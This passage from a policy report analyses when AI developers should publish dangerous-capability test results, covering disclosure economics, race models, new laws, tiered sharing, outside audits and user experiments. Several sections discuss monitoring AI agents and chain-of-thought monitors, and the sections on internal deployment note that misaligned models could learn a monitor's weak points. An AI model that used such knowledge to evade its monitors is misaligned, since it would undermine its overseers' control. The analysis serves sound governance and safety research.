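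Dai and colleagues call a reader's belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by revealing the truth to a reader who holds it. When the reader's possible actions run in order from worst to best for the sender, hidden tests can reduce the sender's payoff only if the sender's best first test would leave the reader with a belief that isn't credible. In the prosecutor's case, a judge who thinks there is a 50% chance of guilt already convicts, so a further test can't help the prosecutor, and suspicion of hidden tests doesn't reduce the prosecutor's payoff.

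Readers have reason to suspect hidden tests when 20% of the developer's customers are cautious. The developer's best rule left some readers with a 40% chance of danger, at which only the tolerant customers used the model. Proof that the model was safe would have won over the cautious customers too. The stronger rule, which left readers at 10% or 100%, doesn't raise this suspicion, because everyone already uses the model at 10%. Suspicion could therefore push a developer towards the stronger rule, which serves its customers better.

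The damage also disappears if readers know how many further tests are possible. A developer that can run only three more can prove it is hiding nothing by publishing three more results, even if the tests are uninformative. Registering one planned test in advance makes that test credible, but readers still can't tell whether the developer ran others. To rule out hidden tests, the register would have to include every test of the same danger, or set a limit that someone outside the company can check. Checking is difficult because a developer can easily rerun a set of questions, though an outside laboratory that controls access to the test could count the attempts.

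Registration also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite an audit of 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results in the United States in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% did so within the one-year limit, though drug companies have dealt with such rules for much longer than AI developers have.

### Rivals as readers

Customers who learn that a model is dangerous usually become more careful. Rival developers may not, because they also learn from a dangerous-capability result how far ahead or behind they are.

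*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

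Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and has a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a limit of 1. With a rival at 1.2, the lead is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. With a rival at 0.2, the leader chooses full safety and the chance falls to zero.

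Averaging over all possible pairs of teams gives these risks:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but AI developers that test their models learn their own capabilities. The last two columns therefore show the effect of publication, which differs between the rows. In the first row, publication increases the danger because it shows capable teams that they are in a close race, when they would otherwise have been fairly careful. In the second row, skill matters little compared with cutting corners, and teams mind losing less. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks there, and publication reduces the danger by showing some of them that they are well ahead.

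The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their race between two states, the chance of winning depends on the lead and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and over 99% if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and a small lead isn't worth risking a disaster, so even close rivals remain careful. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making capabilities public raises the risk only when *m* is above about 6, and lowers it in less decisive races.

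Their historical examples illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, the United States thought it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only 4, so better information might have prevented the rush. The public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead, and the country sped up a delayed satellite programme. These cases show that information changed the pace of a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety, which nobody measured. The authors also chose them to illustrate a model they already had.

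Emery-Xu and colleagues also pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, contrary to what the earlier race model predicts. They attribute this to progress being uncertain enough to make cutting corners unattractive. Concern for reputation could produce the same behaviour. They warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

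A developer that wants to warn customers without encouraging a close race could publish a band, which reveals less than a score about its exact lead. A capability result is also evidence of how dangerous the technology is, which might slow everyone down, but all these models include only what the result shows about who is winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited AI disaster would barely slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, because the reward for being first would remain. It could even speed up the race. Suppose two developers each put the chance of disaster at 10% if they win and 20% if the other does. Each believes that winning reduces the expected damage by a tenth of the disaster's size. If they learn that the disaster would be twice as bad, this incentive to win doubles. On this argument, a warning slows the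 race only if it is severe enough to lead to new rules that change what developers gain or lose, such as liability or an agreement to share enormous profits. A published test result would normally be a weaker shock than a disaster.

Rivals may also not believe the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, models two laboratories that receive private warnings and decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. The sender benefits if its warning slows a rival, so the rival may suspect exaggeration. If a laboratory discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse, it can destroy trust in the evidence that the two share. The laboratories also demand too much evidence before acting because they fear losing their position, so even a convincing warning may not lead them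 to act together. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, which is a reason to publish methods that a competitor can repeat.

A leading developer may want customers to think its own model is safe and rivals to think such models are dangerous. Customers therefore suspect a developer of understating danger, while rivals suspect it of overstating it. If the developer says nothing, a customer fears a bad result, while a rival may conclude that it had nothing frightening to show. This weakens unravelling, which depends on readers agreeing about what a developer would want to hide.

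### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped set up the testing group ARC Evals, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that testers should publish much more. He wanted them to share test results and methods, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and even small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He thought a better understanding of AI capabilities could realistically cut the risk from powerful AI by tens of percent. In what he called a wild guess, he estimated that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

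The main benefit is avoiding surprises. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, and may wrongly believe that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are likely to respond to what AI has been shown to do. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mainly inform those outside the field.

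Christiano accepted that impressive results attract money and show researchers where to improve, but thought that many other things limit progress, including talent, computer chips and funding. He also argued that earlier investment leaves fewer easy gains for later. For agents built from language models, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later. That is a net benefit if an extra day later is worth more than two extra days now. He thought it probably is, because safety research and political attention should both increase as systems become more powerful.

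That calculation depends heavily on the half-day estimate. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, the exchange is worthwhile if a later day is worth at least 1.1 days now. At 0.1, a later day must be worth ten, and at 0 the exchange is never worthwhile. He reasoned that the figure is lower for areas that already attract heavy investment. It has therefore probably fallen for agents, which were a much smaller business in 2023. Others have argued that early progress creates momentum that speeds up later progress too. Christiano disagreed, but acknowledged that the question isn't completely straightforward.

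Christiano's argument concerns how fast the whole field moves, so it doesn't answer the worry that publication shows two rivals how close they are. He also wrote mostly about AI systems escaping human control. A detailed report also informs people looking for a weapon, who, unlike AI researchers, may not already know which model is best for the purpose. Christiano noted that opponents of sharing had mostly not set out their case, which makes his comparison of harms and benefits hard to check. His argument is strongest for results that would correct a widespread underestimate of what models can do without explaining how to repeat the harmful task.

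### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A law could require developers to publish every result. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue that such a duty is better for consumers if it doesn't change how much firms know about their products' risks. But firms learn more about those risks when they can withhold bad findings, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) analysed a similar problem.

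Suppose a test costs a developer as much as a 0.1 drop in readers' estimate of its model's safety, and developers don't know how safe their models are until they test them. If publication is voluntary, readers who see no result suspect that the developer is hiding one. Every developer then has reason to test, because it can publish a good result, and if it hides a bad one, it has lost only the cost of the test compared with not testing. So they all test, and unravelling leads them to publish all the results. On average, a developer gets a safety estimate of 0.5 and spends 0.1 on the test.

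Now suppose the law requires developers to publish all their test results, and everyone obeys. Readers can infer that a developer with no published result has not tested, so they keep their estimate for its model at 0.5. Testing would cost the developer 0.1, and readers' estimate would still be 0.5 on average. No developer tests, so no results are published.

A public register of tests has the same weakness if testing is optional. When a developer publishes no results and the register lists no tests for it, readers can trust that it isn't hiding any results. But developers then lose a reason to test, because they no longer need to dispel that suspicion.

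Less testing isn't always a loss. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, because part of their gain is only a better price. In the example, suppose a customer's payoff from using a model is its safety minus the customer's limit. If the limit is 0.5, the published results are worth 0.125 to the customer, slightly more than the test costs. If the limit is 0.3, they are worth only 0.045. Results about dangerous capabilities are usually worth more than that, because a developer can repair a fault and outsiders can avoid harm.

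Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need to be free to withhold information. Requiring banks that buy AI models to publish their own trials of them could therefore discourage the banks from running any.

The example also assumes that customers will use an untested model, but cautious customers may not. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and nobody has tested it, only tolerant customers will use it. If a test is published, everyone uses the model when the test raises no alarm, which happens 76% of the time, and nobody uses it otherwise. So if testing is free, a developer that must publish will still test when more than 24% of customers are cautious. A publication mandate is most likely to discourage testing for dangers that customers ignore because the harm falls on other people.

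### Duties to test, liability and safe harbours

The simplest fix is to require testing as well as publication. In the example, this restores all the results at a cost of 0.1 per developer. It works less well if a regulator can't see how hard the developer tried.

Suppose weak elicitation lowers the share of dangerous models that an evaluation flags from 80% to 40%, while the share of safe models it flags stays at 10%. The chance of a clean report rises from 76% to 84%, so a developer has a reason to put less effort into elicitation. Readers who expect this put the chance of danger after a clean report at 14% instead of 5%, and cautious customers, who accept at most a 10% chance, stay away. The developer may end up with fewer users than if it could prove that it had tested properly. A duty to test therefore needs minimum standards for elicitation or an outside tester.

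A duty to publish also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Developers would still have no obligation to look for new ones, and requiring them to publish whatever they found would give them a reason not to look.

A penalty for concealment large enough to bring out every result amounts to a mandate, and developers can still avoid it by not testing. If half of developers have results, an expected fine of 0.1 lowers the cut-off for publishing from 0.41 to 0.32. Full disclosure requires an expected fine of 0.5, because a developer with the worst possible result could otherwise pass as untested and be rated 0.5. If the regulator finds one hidden result in ten, the fine itself must be 5, which is five times the difference between the safest and the most dangerous model.

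Liability can give developers a reason to learn about risks regardless of what they must publish. Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because customers who can expect full compensation no longer need information about risk. If firms pay only when they are negligent, the original problem remains.

Full liability is least realistic for the most severe dangers. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and it ignores nine-tenths of the risk. Courts may also be unable to trace an attack to a particular model, and money can't fully compensate people for deaths. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the damage, but insurers would need the test results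 to assess the risk.

A safe harbour protects a developer from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. In the example, protection worth more than 0.1 to each developer that tests and publishes would make testing worthwhile. It would have to cover bad results as well as good ones, since otherwise developers would still avoid tests they expected to fail. Stopping courts from using a published result as evidence of carelessness makes testing less risky for the developer, but removing liability for the harm itself gives the developer less reason to fix what the test found.

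A narrower protection might preserve more of developers' incentive to look for dangers that no rule lists yet. A developer could report exploratory results confidentially to a regulator and have time to fix the fault before publication. Customers would learn of the fault later, and would have to trust the regulator to act on it in the meantime.

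## Laws, company policies and audits of published reports

Several laws already require developers to report some information to the public and some to an authority. California's SB 53 has done so since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, which thresholds it uses and how it decides whether to deploy a model. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

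Other information goes only to the state. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries about internal use.

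According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they have met the law's requirements. Because the audit concerns compliance, a developer could pass it with a framework that meets the requirements but commits the company to little.

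In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. They publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

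California allows a developer to redact published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Signatories to the EU Code can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The description California requires shows readers that something is missing, which makes it harder for a developer with a bad result to look as if it never ran the test.

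SB 53 requires a summary of results but doesn't specify whether it should contain scores, bands or prose, or how much it should reveal about elicitation. Two developers can therefore both comply while giving readers very different amounts of information.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This supports the usual assumption in economic models that developers can hide results but not falsify them. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with these duties. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat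 of fines gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to run tests "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test every three months.

### Information hazards and the case for tiers

Legislators allow redactions partly because of information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. For example, an evaluation report might reveal which model is best at a harmful task, or which prompts get past its refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, also warns of attention hazards in its *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations. These arise when a report leads people to consider a kind of misuse they might otherwise have overlooked.

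Tiered disclosure tries to reduce these hazards by giving some recipients more detail than others about the same evaluation. Suppose a developer discovers a prompting method that makes its model much better at a dangerous laboratory task. Studying the method would lead to better tests and safeguards, worth $10 million if everyone could study it and $8 million if only a trusted group could. Attackers who learned the method would do $30 million of damage.

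If the developer publishes the method, attackers are certain to learn it, and the net loss is $20 million. If the developer tells only the trusted group, and there is a 10% chance of a leak, the expected net gain is $8 million − $3 million = $5 million. Telling nobody gains nothing, so telling only the trusted group is the best choice.

The answer changes if attackers would probably find the method anyway. If the chance of that were 95%, publication would add only $1.5 million of expected damage and be worth $8.5 million, compared with $7.85 million for telling the trusted group. With these numbers, publication is best only if the chance is at least 93%. People who disagree about whether to publish may therefore be disagreeing about what attackers already know.

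The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the trusted group. If each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking the method, the chance of a leak is about 10% for a group of 20 and 63% for a group of 200. Sharing with the larger group would then do more harm than good.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum's proposal covers 18 kinds of information from biology evaluations. It is deliberately cautious, so information reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. For eight of the 18, the right audience may depend on the evaluation's results.

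| Recipients | Usual contents | Contents that depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' background, study limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, techniques used to enhance the model |
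| Those responsible for safeguards | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The public version should include a model's accuracy on benchmarks, its general level of risk before and after safeguards, and how well any human participants performed. A developer that used a benchmark should show one sample question, but remove hazardous details such as the name of a virus. The public version should also discuss whether the study was large enough and how far its results apply elsewhere.

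Trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. They would receive the complete threat model, or little of it if the possible harm is great enough. Most details of uplift studies would also stay within these networks or remain private.

The last group is much smaller and would usually consist of the developer, the evaluator and any national security agency that needs the information to make a decision. A developer could tell more people about a weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. It could also tell a trusted network that a model has a weakness without revealing which model or how to exploit it.

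The Frontier Model Forum gives conflicting advice about whether to name a public model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. It recommends naming models that are already public, because outside security experts may then be able to help, even though this may increase the hazard. But it advises against naming a model if the test finds such a weakness.

A bigger disagreement concerns elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM checklist calls for developers to publish their elicitation methods. The Forum would keep these techniques within trusted networks because attackers could copy them. It acknowledges that many experts favour publishing them, and suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation and the general type of technique, such as giving the model tools. This would help readers spot a careless test without giving attackers instructions,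 but it wouldn't let anyone repeat the test.

Some experts consulted by the Forum think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because such a claim needs outside scrutiny and there is less dangerous detail to hide. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The public would then learn the most about the safest models, as it does under voluntary certification.

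When a developer decides what to disclose based on the result, leaving out a detail can hint at what the result was. If it normally publishes sample tasks and then stops, attackers may suspect that it has found something they could use. The developer could avoid this by deciding in advance never to publish sample tasks, but then readers would not see the harmless ones either.

Tiers also leave most readers unable to check the conclusion. Confidential evidence can't directly persuade a reader who doubts the test. It can help if someone who has seen it publishes an independent verdict, but how much it helps depends on how much the reader trusts that person. A rival developer or a supplier in the trusted network may have the expertise to judge the evidence but also a commercial reason to slant its verdict.

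### What outside reviewers can publish

Outside reviewers can help the public more if they have good access and the right to publish their findings. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in a developer's offices and can examine its internal systems, question its staff and read its documents. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first such assessment at a frontier AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

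*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four levels of public reporting on such a review:

| Public report | What readers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may take the review itself as a good sign |
| Summary | Main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't judge the evidence |
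| Detailed report | Methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | More work and more risk of exposing secrets |

The paper recommends a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see a draft, correct factual errors and redact a narrow range of sensitive information, but the evaluators would have the final say over the text. The evaluators would also state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would then publish a timetable for the recommendations it planned to follow and explain why it rejected any others.

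Developers might be more willing to host reviews if the agreement had an exit clause that let them block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. Suppose 20% of reviews find a serious weakness, and developers block all of those reports, plus 10% of the others for confidentiality. Then 71% of the blocked reports would be ones that found a serious weakness.

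An attentive reader could work out roughly what a blocked report contained, because the statement proves that findings exist. Readers can infer less from silence when a developer may never have run a test. Even the attentive reader still wouldn't know what the weakness was or how to guard against it. A less attentive reader might notice only that independent experts had visited, and feel reassured.

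The developer can also influence the findings if it arranges reviews one at a time, because it may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators have a permanent presence at the company, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do at some sites in the United States. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the staff they are assessing, so colleagues from outside the company could check their conclusions.

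Early reviews gave evaluators less protection than the paper recommends. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. In a separate METR report on four developers, the companies had no power to approve the text, but the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed limiting redactions to information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

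Developers may be reluctant to give evaluators incident reports or board minutes because a court could order their release. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer about such an order and to ask the court for confidential treatment where the law allows, but the court may refuse.

### Models used inside the company

A developer may use a model for months to write code, produce training data or evaluate other models before publishing the model's system card. The 2026 proposal on internal deployments addresses this period of internal use. It covers any model that a developer uses for work that materially shapes its research or infrastructure, including models available to outsiders.

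| Topic | Examples of what to disclose | Risk of disclosure | Suggested precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how much computing power they use | Rivals learn the developer's plans and may speed up | Delay the information, publish only broad figures or tell only regulators |
| Use | Tasks, and how long models work without human direction | Rivals can copy new uses, and critics may object | Publish an outline and give evaluators the details |
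| Safeguards | Monitoring methods, and attempts to defeat them | Attackers or misaligned models learn the weak points | Publish training methods but keep specific defences confidential |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff report incidents | The developer's reputation suffers if its controls are weak | Publish an outline and allow confidential reviews |

Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think would be especially useful without burdening developers much: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

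The paper favors a regular report over an extra section in a system card, because risky internal work can continue between releases. A developer would report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The paper doesn't specify exactly which details belong in each version or what counts as a significant change.

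For example, a reported sudden increase in the computing power that a developer gives to internal models could warn a government that AI systems are taking over more AI research. It could also make rivals fear that they are falling behind. Reporting only broad figures would reduce that fear, but would make it harder for the government to notice small changes.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks if nobody else can examine its models. They think developers have little incentive to do this, because false statements would leave a written record that regulators could later use against them. That deterrent depends on somebody eventually discovering the truth, which is more likely for a public model that thousands of people can test than for one used only inside the company. Access for outside evaluators therefore matters more for internal models, even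 though developers have the most reason to protect them.

### What audits of documents find

Researchers without access to a company can score what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard), then calculated weighted averages. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a developer "may consider".

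Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of every company's policy would score 54%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues describe it as aspirational. The 54% figure is more useful to a regulator, because at least one developer has already adopted each practice that counts toward it.

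The developers differed most clearly in what they promised to disclose. Scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to giving summaries to the public, its staff and its board, and to notifying an authority if a model required stronger protection. OpenAI and Microsoft both scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to tell governments about some dangerous models but did not commit to publishing its results.

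All 12 developers scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Even so, four of them later let METR publish its report without their approval, but that doesn't commit them to doing the same for later reports, when the findings may be worse.

Sometimes a developer instead promises more than it does. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released a month before that version, had cyber results above the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear justification. They recommend change logs because, without them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has learned something new or lowered its standards.

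Readers have a few reasons to be cautious about the rankings. SaferAI, which carried out the audit, had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. The audit also used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Finally, rankings depend on which documents are counted. This audit gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

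The sample includes only companies that published something. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but hadn't produced them. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The median of 18% therefore describes the more forthcoming companies in the industry.

Frameworks contain promises about future tests, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines reports of past ones. It covers 20 documents from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scores each document on nine topics, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The scores measure only how thoroughly a document reports, so a document could get full marks on the review of its methods by openly saying that nobody had reviewed them and explaining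 why.

| Topic | Reports with any information | Reports with comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 20 | 5 |
| How they tested it | 20 | 3 |
| Reasons for their choices | 18 | 4 |
| Limitations | 18 | 8 |
| Review and communication | 18 | 4 |
| Assumptions | 12 | 0 |
| Who the evaluators were | 12 | 3 |
| Their access and resources | 7 | 0 |
| How the developer chose and paid them | 3 | 0 |

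The reports most often left out information that readers need to judge whether to believe the results: whether the evaluators had enough time, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and who paid them. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about how evaluators were selected or paid. The reports often described the test itself, but without this background readers can't tell how thorough it was.

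Staufer and colleagues also found that reporting can vary within a single developer. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. Omissions are therefore hard to interpret, because readers can't assume that a developer reports a topic whenever it has good news. All 20 documents predate California's law, so the figures are a better guide to voluntary reporting than to current practice.

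A more recent audit looks in detail at chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another system can read this text and raise an alarm if the model appears to be planning something harmful. This works only if the text is readable and reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chose five things developers should disclose. The first is giving qualified outsiders access to the full reasoning text and relevant details of the model's design. The others are how readable the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the monitor gains from reading the text instead of watching only the model's actions. They then checked recent system cards and research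 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including disclosures up to mid-October 2026.

All three developers fully reported how much the monitor gains from the reasoning text. Each received only a "partial" mark on the other four items, which might mean that it tested a single area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave a summary instead of the full data. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. Their marks support only the weaker conclusion that developers can report something about every item. No developer has yet shown that full reporting is practical for four of the five.

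Even full reporting may not make models comparable. The three developers use different tasks, conditions and measures, so their results for the monitor's gain can't be compared directly. Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly because developers might then train their models to do well on those tests alone. A regulator setting any reporting standard faces the same choice between a fixed test, which makes developers easier to compare, and a flexible one, which is harder to game and can improve as methods do.

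The choice of the five items also involved judgement, and close calls could easily have gone the other way. Davies and an earlier co-author scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them. They defined only the lowest and highest scores. Nobody else scored the candidates independently, though about ten researchers commented on the leading ones.

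### What audits cannot show about readers

Stelling and colleagues suggest that public ratings could help investors, customers and regulators, and encourage developers to protect their reputations. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts about how evaluators should report their work. None of these audits measured whether typical readers opened a document, understood it or changed a decision because of it. A high-scoring system card could have little effect on the public if few people outside the industry read it, and a single alarming sentence from a low-scoring card could spread widely.

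Audits of this kind also generally give credit for disclosure regardless of who receives the information. A developer that followed the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep its elicitation methods confidential could lose marks under STREAM. Whether it should lose them depends on how much the methods would help attackers, and an auditor can't determine that by checking whether the report includes them.

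A completeness score also doesn't show which omissions matter to which readers. In the earlier example, weak elicitation meant a 14% chance of danger after a clean report instead of 5%, which is too high for the cautious customer but not for the tolerant one. A report that covered nine out of ten topics but left out elicitation would score 90%, yet the cautious customer couldn't make a decision from it. The omission wouldn't matter to the tolerant customer, who would accept either level of risk.

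## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to AI risk information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, varied what participants knew about a set of AI systems and recorded which systems they used. This is close to the question of how much to disclose, but the systems were simulated and the participants were online workers. The experiment therefore shows how people use quality labels in general rather than how they read system cards.

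### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

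Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones, and low for the other bad ones. One further group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems and one good one, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

Erlei and colleagues compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule and maximizes average earnings. They assumed people would get about 55% of answers right on their own. The figures below follow from the design.

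| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Correct answers from a system picked at random | Correct answers from a system with a high label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time should therefore always delegate when three systems are bad. With six bad systems, they should delegate only if they can see the labels, and with nine, only if they have full information. Participants delegated less as the number of bad systems rose, but the change was much too small. Across the groups that saw names or accuracy labels, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. The labels did not significantly change how often they delegated.

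The labels changed which systems people chose. They cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 91% when three were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. People with labels earned 36, 24 and 8 more coins per ten decisions, respectively, though the 8-coin gain was not statistically significant. Labels helped least when bad systems were most common, partly because most of the systems with high labels were then bad too. A safety label that dangerous models sometimes receive would likewise become less useful if dangerous models became common.

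People with full information avoided the bad systems but delegated only 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, almost a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, distrust of AI and risk aversion as possible reasons. Risk aversion is the least convincing, because every correct answer paid the same, so a 90% chance of being paid was better than a 55% chance however cautious a person was. Participants' ratings of their own willingness to take risks also didn't predict how often they delegated.

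Erlei and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many of the ten systems were bad. People guessed too high when few were bad and too low when many were, and they didn't improve significantly with practice.

The experiment left out two difficulties that readers of system cards face. Its labels were always truthful, so participants did not have to decide whether to believe the publisher. Its bad systems gave their own users wrong answers, whereas a model with dangerous capabilities may work well for its user and harm someone else.

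### Known and vague probabilities

A system card may describe a risk in words or as a range instead of giving a single probability. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to a vague risk in a choice about privacy. The 610 participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or hand over personal data to get an AI-personalised basket worth 35. The data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would cost them 30 coins. Some knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

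For comparison, some participants handed over data but faced a random surcharge instead of a leak, with the same cost and probability. At a 30% probability, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 9 = 26 coins on average. Even at 50% it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket, so participants who cared only about average earnings had no reason to refuse it.

| Possible extra cost | Chose AI when the chance was 30% | Chose AI when the chance was 10–50% |
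|---|---|---|
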